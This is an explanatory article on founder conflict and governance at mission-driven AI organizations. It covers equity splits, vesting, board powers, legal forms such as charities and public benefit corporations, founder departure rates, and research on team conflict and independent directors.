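# Founding team conflict and governance breakdown in mission-driven AI organizations

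## Founders, shares, boards and legal missions

Founding team conflict is disagreement among the people who start an organization, serious enough to threaten their work together. It occurs in startups of every kind and has recurred at artificial intelligence companies. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, left its board in 2018 and later sued fellow founders. In November 2023 the board dismissed another founder, chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many AI organizations are also mission-driven, meaning that their founding documents or public commitments put a social purpose beside or above profit. Usually the purpose is to make powerful AI benefit people and not harm them. Founders can therefore disagree about the purpose as well as about money and jobs, and the rules that determine who wins also partly determine what happens to that purpose.

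A founder, or cofounder, is a person the organization names as having started it. This definition excludes early employees, even those who joined a month later, which is sometimes unfair.

### How founders divide a company

A company belongs to its shareholders, who at first are usually just the founders. Each share is a claim on the company's value and normally carries one vote. Founders agree on the split among themselves, often before the company is worth anything. Walker (2026), in *Two-Founder Startups Split Equity More Equally Than Larger Teams*, examined how shares were divided before any funding at 40,228 American startups that keep their share records with the software company Carta. Among two-founder teams in 2025, 44 percent split the shares equally, and the median split was 51 to 49. Larger teams tend to give one person, usually the chief executive, more than the others. The median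 split is 45, 33 and 20 percent for three founders (medians need not add up to 100) and 36, 22, 17, 12 and 8 percent for five.

Founders then sell part of the company to investors in rounds, called seed, Series A, Series B and so on. In each round the investors receive new shares, which shrink everyone else's fraction. According to Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), the median founding team holds about 56 percent after the seed round, 36 percent after Series A and 16.1 percent at Series C, when the employees' pool of shares is slightly larger than the founders' stake. AI founders give up a little less, holding 27.3 percent at Series B against 21.8 percent for other founders. These are medians for ordinary startups, so they are a rough guide at best to a laboratory that raises billions before it sells anything.

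Vesting means earning shares over time, so that a person who leaves early forfeits the unearned part. A founder receives all the shares at the start, for almost nothing, and the company holds a right to buy back the unearned ones, which lapses gradually as the shares vest. According to the law firm Manatt's *Founder's Stock*, the most common schedule lasts four years with a one-year "cliff", meaning that nothing vests for twelve months, then a quarter vests at once, and the rest vests monthly.

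In a hypothetical company with 19,200 shares, four founders each hold 4,800, or 25 percent. (The 4,800 comes from an example by the law firm Mintz (2022); real startups issue millions of shares.) One founder leaves after 18 months. On her first anniversary 1,200 of her shares vested, and another 100 vested in each of the next six months, so she keeps 1,800. The company may buy back the other 3,000 at the price she paid or their current value, whichever is lower. Cooley GO's *Founder Basics*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, gives a default issue price of $0.0001 a share, at which the 3,000 shares would cost the company 30 cents. The repurchased shares no longer count toward the total, so she owns 11.1 percent of the remaining 16,200, and each of the other founders' stakes rises from 25 to 29.6 percent. If she had left after eleven months, she would have kept nothing. Without vesting, she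 would have kept her full 25 percent and benefited from the other three founders' work in the years after she left.

Founders accept vesting from one another to prevent that last outcome, which gives one of them a free ride, and because investors will probably demand it anyway, perhaps on worse terms. But vesting terms typically don't distinguish between a founder who resigns and one whom the others push out, so whoever can dismiss a founder can also cut that founder's stake. Some founders negotiate "acceleration", under which their remaining shares vest early if someone buys the company, or if a buyer then dismisses them without cause. Cooley GO urges caution about extending this to every dismissal, since the legal meaning of "cause" usually covers theft and dishonesty but not weak leadership.

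Founders can hold a larger share of the votes than of the equity if they own supervoting shares, which often carry ten or more votes each and normally become ordinary shares if they pass outside the founders and their families. A founding team with 16.1 percent of the equity, which is typical at Series C, would still cast about 66 percent of the votes if its shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one. Google, Facebook and Zoom all had supervoting shares, but they are fairly rare because most investors object to them.

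### What a board can do

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Under *Directors and Officers* in the Delaware Code, which governs many American startups, a board of directors manages the business or oversees the people who do. Unless the company's own rules differ, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present makes decisions.

The most important power in a founders' quarrel is power over the chief executive. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Delaware judge Laster (2026) repeated the saying that a board's most important task is "to hire, monitor, and fire the CEO". Shareholders cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They have to replace the directors first and leave the dismissal to the new ones. *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, describes a ruling that struck down a bylaw shareholders had adopted to let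 themselves dismiss officers.

A founder who is chief executive often also has a board seat and a block of shares, and dismissal ends only the job. In a company with shareholders, removing a director takes a majority of the voting shares, and vested shares stay with their owner. A dismissed founder can therefore stay on the board, or remain the largest shareholder, and use that position to continue the dispute.

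The Demoulas case, about the family grocery chain Market Basket, shows how a chief executive can be dismissed and the limits on doing so. Arthur T. Demoulas, the chief executive, owned 28.4 percent of the company, and his three sisters owned 20.4 percent each, or 61.2 percent together. From 2019 the sisters used their votes to replace his allies on the five-seat board with outsiders, one at a time, and by October 2023 the outsiders held three seats. In 2025 those three directors suspended him and later dismissed him, although the business was doing well. Laster upheld the dismissal in April 2026, finding that the three had acted in good faith and were not beholden to the sisters. Once a court finds this, it does not ask whether the decision was the best one.

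An earlier board had dismissed Demoulas in 2014, apparently also lawfully. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. Demoulas and his sisters then paid $1.6 billion to buy out the cousins who had fired him, and he returned to his old job. A board with the legal right to remove a popular chief executive can still lose if the staff leave too.

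By default, shareholders elect directors at a yearly meeting, where the candidates with the most votes win (Delaware Code, *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*). Startups usually negotiate over seats instead, and shareholder agreements give particular groups the right to name directors. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) discusses a court case involving such an arrangement. Founders may fill some seats and investors others, with one or more left for independent directors, who are neither executives nor investors' representatives. A company's charter can also attach the right to elect directors to a special class of shares. Anthropic issued such a class to trustees with no financial stake, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman.

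Two founders who each hold half the shares cannot outvote one another, and neither can two equal camps on a four-seat board. A deadlock rule sets out in advance what happens when the decision-makers are evenly split or cannot agree. It might give one director a second vote, which Delaware permits, bring in an independent director to break ties, or require one side to buy out the other at a price set by a formula. Founders without such a rule leave the matter to a judge. A Delaware court may appoint a custodian to run the company if a divided board threatens the company with irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot end the division. The court can even order a sale, as the Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015) describes in the case of Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, cofounders of a solvent and quite profitable translation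 business.

### Three legal forms for a mission

Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so serves shareholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Founders who want a mission to count for its own sake need a different legal form, and there are three main ones.

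The oldest legal form is the charity. It has no shareholders, so its founders have nothing to vest and no votes as owners, only their jobs and any board seats they hold. Directors generally choose their own successors. *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits* (Aprill and Horwitz, 2025) takes its statement of their duty from the American Law Institute: they must act in "the best interests of the charity in light of its purposes". Directors therefore owe loyalty to the charity's purposes, and its survival or growth counts only as a means to them. The people a charity exists to help cannot enforce this duty, and courts routinely turn away students who sue their universities over how the trustees govern. Enforcement falls to the state's attorney general. In most states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, or NAAG (2021), nobody else has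 the power and standing to act against misuse of charitable funds or breaches of duty by directors. The legal scholar Linda Sugin adds that fellow directors can sue, but donors generally cannot. The tools listed in NAAG's *Charities Regulation 101* include suits against directors, settlements with continuing supervision and dissolution of the organization. How much this protects a mission day to day depends on how closely one public office can watch thousands of charities.

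A charity cannot sell shares, which makes it much harder to pay for expensive computers. The second form, nonprofit control, gets around this by having a charity's board govern a company with outside investors. OpenAI adopted it in 2019. The charity's directors still owe their duties to its purposes, and the attorney general can still enforce them. The company's directors have separate duties, which depend on the company's founding documents. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans in open letters of the same name, pointed out that a subsidiary's directors need not put the mission first unless those documents require it. The charity can normally replace company directors who stray from the mission, but only after they have done so and only if its own board is paying attention. When the same people sit on both boards, even they may find it hard to tell which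 duty governs a given decision.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, distinguish mission-controlled companies without outside investors, such as Mozilla and Bosch, from those with them, such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk. At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, the controlling body's mission fits well with making money, so the arrangement seldom hurts anyone. It is much harder on investors where the mission may require giving up profit, because they cannot remove the people who decide how much to give up. Fried and Reiter call these decision-makers "agents without principals".

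A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Delaware created the form in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and the statute expressly rules out any duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2 percent is a $2 billion stake. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

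A Delaware court first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in a case summarized in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private company that needed cash had borrowed it from two existing investors, and the loan could convert into shares and raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85. Other shareholders complained that the board's committee had not properly looked for a better deal. Directors who sell control of a conventional company must seek the best value for shareholders, but the judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that value with other interests, including the mission. The judge dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had challenged only the financial side of an informed, disinterested decision. The ruling should reassure directors who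 put the mission ahead of the price, but the same protection covers informed, disinterested directors who give the mission very little weight.

### Three kinds of conflict

Researchers who study teams sort disagreements into three kinds, and *How and when conflicts among co-founder entrepreneurs lead to their exit intentions*, from the French business school IÉSEG, applies them to founders. Task conflict is disagreement over what to do, as when one founder wants to release the product this month and the other wants to test it for another quarter. Process conflict is disagreement over how to do the work and who does it. Founders who agree on the release may still dispute which of them gives the final approval. Relationship conflict is personal incompatibility or dislike, as when two founders find each other's manner insulting and begin to avoid meetings that both need to attend.

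Real quarrels mix these kinds of conflict, and the people involved have reasons to describe them selectively. A founder who leaves a mission-driven organization looks better leaving over safety than over a rude colleague. Those who stay may prefer to attribute the split to personality. Public accounts of a split therefore need some care, especially when they come from one side.

A founder's departure also does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong with the mission. An organization can abandon its purpose while keeping all its founders, or lose half of them in trying to preserve it. Does research on ordinary startup founders predict how the founders of AI laboratories and AI safety charities fall out? Which arrangements, such as vesting, supervoting shares and control by a charity, have kept these organizations together or true to their purpose, and which have failed?

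## How often founding teams break up and what predicts it

The share records Carta uses for its figures on equity splits also show when founders leave. Carta sometimes reports the percentage of founders who left and sometimes the percentage of companies that lost a founder, and one figure can be twice the other for the same group of startups.

### Counting founders and counting companies

Walker (2025), in *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding*, calculated how often founders left American companies that had incorporated between early 2016 and mid-2023 and raised at least one round of venture capital. The sample was 22,352 founders who had started in teams of two or three. Within three years, 17.1 percent of those who started in the first quarter of 2017 had left, compared with nearly a quarter of those who started in late 2021. Walker leaves open whether companies have changed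 in some lasting way or whether the shortage of funding after 2021 drove people out.

The other rate is the share of companies that have lost at least one founder. Walker (2026), in *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining*, examined 18,920 American companies that started with exactly two founders between 2016 and 2025 and had raised money from venture capitalists or wealthy individuals. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6 percent had lost a founder by the fourth year. Breakups peaked in 2020 to 2022 and seem to have declined slightly since, although the newest companies have had only a year or two to lose a founder.

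Suppose 100 companies have two founders each, and 34 of the 200 founders leave. The founder departure rate is 17 percent, but the share of companies that have lost a founder can range from 17 percent, if founders leave only in pairs, to 34 percent, if no company loses both.

People often confuse the share of founders who leave with the share of teams that lose a founder. *The Brutal Math of Co-Founder Breakups*, an article on SaaStr, a website for software entrepreneurs, presents a departure rate of about 23 percent of founders as "nearly one in four founding teams" losing someone. If each founder had a 23 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, 41 percent of two-person teams and 54 percent of three-person teams would lose at least one. Walker makes a milder version of the same mistake, writing beneath the company-level figures that about a quarter of founders will leave before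 their shares have fully vested. If a quarter of two-founder companies lose one person each, only an eighth of the founders have left.

The rates also depend on which companies Carta includes. An earlier count, *Cofounder Breakups Are Becoming Slightly More Common* (Walker, 2025), covered 76,978 founders in teams of two or three. It found that 20.3 percent of companies founded in 2017 had lost a founder by the fourth year, compared with 25.6 percent in the later count. One would expect the earlier figure to be higher, since a team of three has more people to lose. The 20.3 percent may be a share of founders rather than companies. Either way, a difference of a few points between two of these figures probably means little. IÉSEG's article cites research in which nearly 40 percent of entrepreneurial teams lost at least one member within five years.

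Departure rates are only a rough measure of conflict between founders. Walker notes that the counts probably miss some disputes because a quarrel can end the business. They also leave out teams that split before finding an investor, but include founders who left because they were ill or bored, or had a better offer. Serious conflict may therefore be more or less common than these rates suggest.

### The claim that 65 percent of startups fail through founder conflict

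Advice to founders often includes the claim that 65 percent of startups fail because the cofounders fall out. Noam Wasserman, then a professor at Harvard Business School, did much to spread this figure. In his Stanford talk *Reasons for Failure in High-Potential Startups* (2012), he described finding it in an old article and spending the next dozen years on the subject. In his telling, 65 percent of the reasons for failure were "people problems", meaning tensions between founders, or between founders and the people they hired. He gave the same account in the video series *Founder's Dilemmas*, where he credited the Harvard professor William Sahlman. By 2012 The Harvard Crimson was reporting that startups are most likely to fail because of "personal disagreements" within their management teams.

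*What Do Venture Capitalists Do* (Gorman and Sahlman, 1989) reports on a questionnaire sent to about 100 venture capitalists in December 1984, of whom 49 replied. The article is not about founder conflict, but one question asked investors to think of up to three companies that had done badly enough to endanger their independent existence, and to pick and rank the main causes from a list. The answers covered 96 companies. Investors named "ineffective senior management" as a cause in 91 of them and ranked it first in 62 (65 percent).

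Conflict among founders was not on the list. The other choices included weak managers in areas such as finance, a market that failed to develop, competition and late products. Investors could also write in causes, but the ones Gorman and Sahlman mention, such as a lack of financing and poor cost control, do not include quarrels. A chief executive can be ineffective without having a cofounder. The investors blamed management alone for only seven companies, all described by the same three respondents, and in about half of the 96 they also cited delayed or unsuccessful product development.

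Gorman and Sahlman had doubts about the investors' answers. The investors dealt mostly with senior managers, so they were likely to blame them for any failure. When a company struggles, the entrepreneur wants to keep it alive and the investor wants to save the money, and each may come to find the other unreasonable. Respondents had also initiated the dismissal of three chief executives on average, which gave them a reason to believe those executives were the problem.

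In the survey, experienced investors in 1984 blamed the leaders of troubled companies more than the companies' products or markets. Some of those leaders were probably in conflict with their cofounders, but we can't tell how many from these answers.

The findings of a newer survey have changed in a similar way as they were retold. In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions* (2016), Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists, who attributed success and failure more to the team than to the business. BusinessWorld's *Founder strife blamed for startup failures* reported this as about 55 percent of startups failing because of people problems. But the survey recorded investors' opinions, and a team can also disappoint its investors for reasons other than conflict, such as inexperience or lack of ability.

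### Wanting to leave and actually leaving

Research on why founders split up mostly measures whether they want to leave, because few leave during a short study. Ettner's *Till Exit Do Us Part* adapted a method from research on marriage, in which psychologists filmed newlyweds arguing for 15 minutes, followed them for up to 20 years, and found that contempt was the strongest predictor of divorce. At the Technical University of Munich, Ettner and colleagues filmed more than 100 two-person startup teams discussing something they still disagreed about, and monitored their stress. Three and six months later, they asked the founders how satisfied they were with each other and whether they had thought about leaving or had already left.

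Founders who showed more contempt, such as by rolling their eyes or sarcastically calling the other person "my little prince", were less satisfied three months later and more likely to want to leave. Founders whose stress rose most during the argument, compared with a neutral conversation, were the most likely to say after six months that they intended to leave. Ettner reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and does not say whether contempt still predicted anything at six months.

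Few of these founders can have left by then. If 17 to 25 percent of founders leave over three years, at a steady pace, about six to eight out of 200 would leave in six months, which is too few to show much about what predicts departures. A related conference paper by Wimmer, Treffers and Welpe (2025), listed on the project's page, *The Research Goal*, has "Entrepreneurial Team Member Exits" in its title, but the outcomes listed in the title are satisfaction and intent to leave.

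Rahman Ullah's study of 178 entrepreneurs in Pakistan, which IÉSEG published in summary in 2026, also measured intentions to leave. Relationship conflict, or personal dislike, directly increased founders' intention to leave. Conflict over what to do (task conflict) or over how to do it and who should do it (process conflict) did so only when it provoked anger, fear, guilt or frustration. Founders who managed their own and other people's emotions well had fewer negative feelings during conflicts and less desire to leave. These findings are plausible, but cause and effect could also run the other way. A founder who has already decided to leave may come to dislike a cofounder, or remember an old argument about strategy as a personal one.

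Unlike the 65 percent claim, Wasserman's own research counted founders who had actually left. It covered nearly 10,000 founders of American technology and life-science startups. *A Co-Founder Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2012) reports that only 16 percent of the ventures had a single founder, and that more than half of the teams consisted of people who knew each other socially and not through work. Friends made up 43 percent of the teams, according to the *Founder's Dilemmas* series. Teams of friends were about as stable as others at first but then lost founders significantly faster, and teams of relatives did even worse. Former coworkers stayed together best, and even near-strangers did better than friends and relatives. *Don't Start a Company with Your Friends* (Grant, 2014) reports that each friendship within a team raised the rate of founder turnover by 28.6 percent.

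Wasserman's explanation is that friends assume they already trust each other and want the same things, so they put off awkward conversations that strangers know they need to have. They may also not know how well a friend works, and find it very hard to demote one. This seems plausible, but these founders chose their partners. People who start a company with a friend may have less experience, or fewer talented colleagues to ask, so their teams might have been fragile anyway. Wasserman also thinks that friendship produces some of the best teams as well as some of the worst.

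### What conflict does to teams in general

Researchers have studied conflict much more in ordinary work teams than among founders. They usually ask team members how much friction or disagreement there is and compare the answers with the team's performance. A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many such studies. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

*Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled 30 studies and found task conflict about as harmful as personal conflict, although textbooks around 2000 taught that it was mostly useful because it made people think harder. In 2012, Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found no harm from task conflict. Their analysis reappears in *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013). The newest of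 these analyses, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covers 268 samples, and its estimate of the harm from task conflict falls between those two. It also adds status conflict, a struggle over rank and influence within the team.

| Average correlation with team performance | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task conflict | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
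| Relationship conflict | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
| Process conflict | not separate | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| Status conflict | not included | not included | −0.38 |

De Dreu and Weingart counted disputes over procedures and resources as task conflict, which may explain some of the difference in the first row. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation for task conflict falls between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 percent of settings, so in some settings, teams that disagree more about the work tend to perform better. Even the strongest average correlation, −0.38 for status conflict, accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in performance between teams.

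Founders are perhaps most like top management teams. De Wit found a slightly positive correlation between task conflict, such as arguments about strategy, and performance in those teams (0.09), against −0.21 for teams lower in the hierarchy. But Yuan and colleagues, who had more studies, found no noticeable difference for top management teams. Their result for status conflict matters more here, because founders who argue over who should be chief executive are arguing about rank as well as the division of work.

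De Wit's correlations are more negative for commitment, which is closer than performance to the question of who leaves: −0.31 for task conflict, −0.47 for relationship conflict and −0.54 for process conflict, though the last figure comes from only eight studies. In Ullah's study, process conflict drove founders away only through bad feeling, whereas in de Wit's data it goes with low commitment at least as strongly as relationship conflict does. Both findings can be true, because de Wit's correlations do not separate the direct effects of a dispute from the effects of the anger it causes.

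These studies nearly always observe conflict rather than create it, so a team may also quarrel because it is failing. Yuan and colleagues found that both relationship and task conflict looked less harmful when someone outside the team judged performance. Task conflict also looked less harmful when researchers measured performance later. Some of the apparent damage probably comes from unhappy members rating their team low on everything. Task and relationship conflict are also hard to separate. Their correlation was 0.54 in De Dreu and Weingart's data, and task conflict looked more harmful in studies where the two were more strongly correlated.

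### Founding alone

Solo founders avoid cofounder conflict, but most advice still favors teams. *Solo vs. Co* (Howell and Bingham, 2019) summarizes the reasons: cofounders bring skills, money and contacts, they share the strain, and most venture capitalists are reluctant to fund a solo founder.

In *Sole Survivors*, Greenberg and Mollick (2020) tested this advice because they found little recent evidence for it. They surveyed people who had raised money between 2009 and 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for projects in advance, and kept those who had gone on to form a company, partnership or nonprofit. Of the resulting 3,526 ventures, 28 percent had one founder and 31 percent had two. After adjustment for industry, experience, money raised and many other factors, the odds that a solo founder had closed or suspended the venture were 54 percent lower than for teams of three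 or more. For example, if 20 percent of the larger teams had closed or suspended their ventures, about 10 percent of comparable solo founders would have. Solo founders also earned more revenue than pairs and about as much as larger teams. NYU Stern, Greenberg's own business school, overstated the revenue result in its *Research Highlights* summary by reporting that solo founders earn more than teams in general.

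Greenberg and Mollick suggest that solo founders avoid the friction of disagreeing with a partner, but they did not measure friction. They call the research descriptive because founders choose whether to work alone, and those who do may be unusually capable. Only 12 percent of the people they emailed finished the survey. Another possible explanation is that one person can keep a small business going for years as a sideline, while three people who need salaries have to close it.

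Nearly half of the ventures were in art-oriented categories such as music and film, so the results are weak evidence about a company that needs many specialists and a lot of computing power. The ventures may be more comparable to the AI safety organizations that are small nonprofits, but solo founders had 42 percent lower odds than larger teams of running a continuing nonprofit or artistic project.

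### Applying the rates to larger teams

Some AI companies started with far more founders than Carta's teams of two or three. Anthropic had seven, and Elon Musk started xAI with eleven others. As a rough benchmark, suppose each founder has a 17 to 25 percent chance of leaving within three years, as in Walker's departure rates, and decides independently of the others. If *p* is that chance, a team of *n* founders keeps everyone with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and loses *n* × *p* people on average.

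A team of seven then has about a 27 percent chance (0.83⁷) of keeping everyone for three years at the lower rate, and about a 13 percent chance (0.75⁷) at the higher one. On average it loses between one and two people. A team of eleven loses about two or three, and its chance of keeping everyone is about 13 percent at the lower rate and 4 percent at the higher one. Losing one or two founders in three years is therefore normal for a large team, and most large teams lose at least one.

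At the higher rate, the calculation gives about a one in four million chance that all eleven founders leave within three years. The real chance must be far greater, because founders do not leave independently. They take sides in the same dispute or lose confidence in the same chief executive. One may leave to start a rival company and invite the others along. Sometimes a departure makes the next one less likely, because the founders who remain after one faction leaves may agree with each other.

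Suppose that three quarters of seven-founder teams get along, and each of their founders has a 10 percent chance of leaving within three years. The other quarter have a serious quarrel, and each of their founders has a 70 percent chance. Overall, 25 percent of founders leave and the average team loses 1.75 people, the same as if every founder independently had a 25 percent chance of leaving. But 36 percent of teams keep everyone, compared with 13 percent if departures were independent, and 16 percent lose five or more founders, compared with about 1 percent. Carta's rates fit both cases equally well, so they give a reasonable guess at the average number of departures but not at how often a team stays whole or collapses.

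The average may not apply to a much larger team. In a company with two founders, a departure removes half of the founding team, which probably makes people hesitate to leave. One of eleven founders can leave without endangering the company, and may have had a smaller part in it from the start. Larger teams also have more relationships that can go wrong, with one pair in a team of two, 21 in a team of seven and 55 in a team of eleven. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict hurt larger teams somewhat more.

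Founders of AI laboratories also receive offers from rivals that few founders in Carta's data will ever see, and a nonprofit's founders have no shares to give up if they leave. None of the studies shows how much these differences change the rates. Wasserman's friendship effect shows why results from small teams should not be extended too far. If each friendship multiplied the turnover rate by 1.286, three founders who were all friends would leave at about twice the rate of founders with no friendships on the team, which is plausible. The same calculation for seven founders who were all friends gives an implausible rate, nearly 200 times as high as without friendships.

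## What research finds about equity, vesting, boards and mixed missions

Founders who know that one of them will probably leave can prepare for it when they divide the shares, agree on vesting and fill the board. Most research on these choices measures financial outcomes, such as how much investors pay for shares or whether the company goes public. Much less tracks what happens to the founders, and very little examines whether a company kept to a social purpose.

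### Equal and unequal splits

*The First Deal* (Hellmann and Wasserman, 2011) uses an annual pay survey of private technology and life-science companies in North America. In 2008 and 2009 the survey also asked how founders had divided their shares and how long they had taken to agree. Among the 511 ventures, with 1,476 founders, about a third of teams had split shares equally, and 47 percent of teams had settled the question within a day.

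They explain this with a simple model of when a founder will ask for more than an equal share. Each founder has a private guess, δ, at how much more they deserve. Raising the subject takes time and is embarrassing, which the model represents as a dollar amount, *k*. If one founder raises it, everyone has to negotiate. A founder therefore speaks up only if δπ > *k*, where π is the value they expect the company to reach. Someone who thinks she deserves five percentage points more of a company worth $1 million could gain $50,000, and may decide that the argument isn't worth it. At $10 million she could gain $500,000 and probably speaks up. The model predicts fewer equal splits in larger teams, where more people might object, and in teams whose founders contribute different things. The data fit both predictions. Equal splits were less common in larger teams and in teams whose members differed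 in startup experience, in the money they had put in, or in whether the idea was theirs.

In an earlier version of *The First Deal*, investors valued companies whose founders split equity equally at close to $5 million before the first outside investment, compared with $5.5 million for the others, a discount of about 10 percent. The main finding of the later, published version is that equal splitters are less likely to raise outside money at all. Both versions attribute the pattern to selection (the kind of team that splits equally also does worse with investors), not to the equal split itself.

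The 2011 version gives three reasons for this reading. First, its model produces a discount even though equal shares do no harm in it. Founders who expect a valuable company have more reason to negotiate, and people who bargain hard with each other probably also bargain hard with investors. Second, Hellmann and Wasserman estimated how likely each team was to split equally, given its size and its members' backgrounds. If equal shares put investors off, the likely equal splits should also go with lower valuations, but only the unlikely ones did. Third, the discount was clear only among equal splitters who had agreed within a day, although the difference between them and those who had negotiated for longer was not statistically significant.

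The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a rough prediction of who splits equally may be too noisy to correlate with anything. Still, the three arguments together make selection the more likely explanation. *How To Divide Founder Equity* (Hellmann, 2021) reports the same contrast for fundraising, in a sample it gives as 1,367 teams (which may be a count of founders), and concludes that founders should have the difficult conversation early. That advice doesn't quite follow. If founders settle equity quickly because they avoid hard subjects, making them talk for a month might not change how they deal with investors or with each other.

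Founding teams that split equity equally are also less likely to change their stakes later, according to *Ownership Dynamics within Founder Teams* (Hellmann, Schure and colleagues, 2019). The study used share registries that startups in British Columbia submitted under a tax credit program, which record every transaction since the founding. Teams that began with nearly equal stakes behaved quite differently, so an exactly equal split seems to express a commitment to equality and not just similar contributions. Changes in relative stakes often came in funding rounds, and were larger when the round was large or the valuation was low. Outside investors care less about the founders' feelings and can press them to renegotiate.

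None of this shows which teams break up. The closest evidence comes from Breugst, Patzelt and Rathgeber (2015), *How should we divide the pie?*, which followed eight startup teams for six months. Founders who thought their equity split was fair treated each other better, which improved relations further, while founders who thought it unfair treated each other worse, and relations deteriorated. According to TUM School of Management (2015), where the three worked, even very unequal splits can seem fair if they match what each person contributes. Some teams that were happy with their split still turned on each other when they faced a threat from outside. The study gives a plausible account of how resentment grows, but eight teams are too few to estimate how often it does.

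The fundraising result matters least for AI companies. It comes from teams averaging 2.9 founders whose companies were worth about $5 million, while investors have competed to put billions into the leading laboratories. Anthropic's seven founders took equal stakes, a very surprising choice under the model for so large a team. If the selection reading is right, that choice is evidence of what those founders wanted from each other, but it does not predict trouble. The findings on fairness probably apply better, even to charities, whose founders can still resent how they divide titles, pay and credit.

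### Vesting limits the cost of a departure

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examines the contracts behind 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies, nearly all from the 1990s. Founders had to vest their shares in 41 percent of the funding rounds and 48 percent of first rounds. About 70 percent of rounds included a non-compete clause, which bars a departing founder from working for another company in the same industry for some time. These figures may not describe venture capital in general, because the researchers already had a relationship with the 14 firms, which were somewhat better than average.

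Kaplan and Stromberg point out that no enforceable contract can force a founder to stay. Vesting and non-compete clauses only make leaving more expensive. In first rounds, founders would own 39.5 percent on average if they met every target and all their shares vested, and 29.6 percent if they met no targets and no shares vested. So on average about a quarter of the founders' stake depended on whether they stayed and met their targets. That fraction must have been larger in the companies that used vesting, since about half did not.

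There seems to be no good study of whether that money keeps anyone from leaving. Kaplan and Stromberg describe contracts but did not track who left. Hellmann and Wasserman asked which teams used vesting, but not on what terms, and found no significant relationship between vesting and equal splits. A proper test would compare similar founders with and without vesting, or follow founders through a change in the usual terms. In Carta's data, roughly a fifth of founders left within three years, when most of them presumably still had unvested shares to lose. This is only weak evidence about the effect of vesting, and some of those founders may have had no choice about leaving.

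So the evidence supports only the claim that a founder who leaves early keeps less of the company, which the vesting terms already guarantee. Kaplan and Stromberg add that vesting strengthens investors' position against a founder who threatens to leave to get better terms. Investors negotiate these clauses largely to protect themselves, so the clauses are not designed to settle quarrels among founders.

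AI laboratories lack some of the conditions that make it expensive for founders to leave. A founder who would forfeit $20 million in unvested shares has a strong reason to stay, unless a rival offers to replace that money, which the largest AI companies can afford to do. Non-compete clauses might prevent this, but California courts generally refuse to enforce them against employees, and many of the leading American laboratories are there. After four years, founders own their shares outright unless they have agreed to a new vesting schedule.

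### Independent directors as tie-breakers

Unlike vesting, a board can decide who stays. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, reconstructed the boards of 7,780 American startups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. Commercial databases often leave out founders' own seats, so they combined one such database with the forms startups file when they raise money privately, and classified the remaining directors by hand. This changed who appeared to control the board in 49 percent of cases, compared with using the commercial database alone.

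The average board had 4.5 members: two investors, 1.7 executives (usually founders) and 0.8 independent directors. At the first funding round, founders and other executives held a majority of board seats in 47 percent of companies. By the second round, the most common arrangement was what Ewens and Malenko call shared control, in which neither side has a majority, and the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth round, investors held a majority in 62 percent of companies. When founders lost their majority, the company moved to shared control 71 percent of the time. When shared control ended, investors gained the majority 85 percent of the time.

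Under shared control, if the founders want to keep the company and the investors want to sell it, the independent director casts the deciding fifth vote. Ewens and Malenko argue that both sides want this arrangement, since founders work harder and investors are more willing to invest when neither side can overrule the other later. As evidence, they report that an independent director with a deciding vote was 19 percent more likely if the first round included an investor with a record of replacing chief executives. Such a director was less likely if the investors had previously backed the same founder or chief executive, presumably because the two sides already trusted each other. Independent directors who joined early also tended to have been founders themselves and to have no earlier ties to either side.

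Ewens and Malenko's study is good evidence about why startups appoint independent directors, but much weaker evidence that those directors settle disputes well, because it covers who sat on boards and not how they voted or what happened afterwards. Investors who often replace founders may also simply prefer more formal boards.

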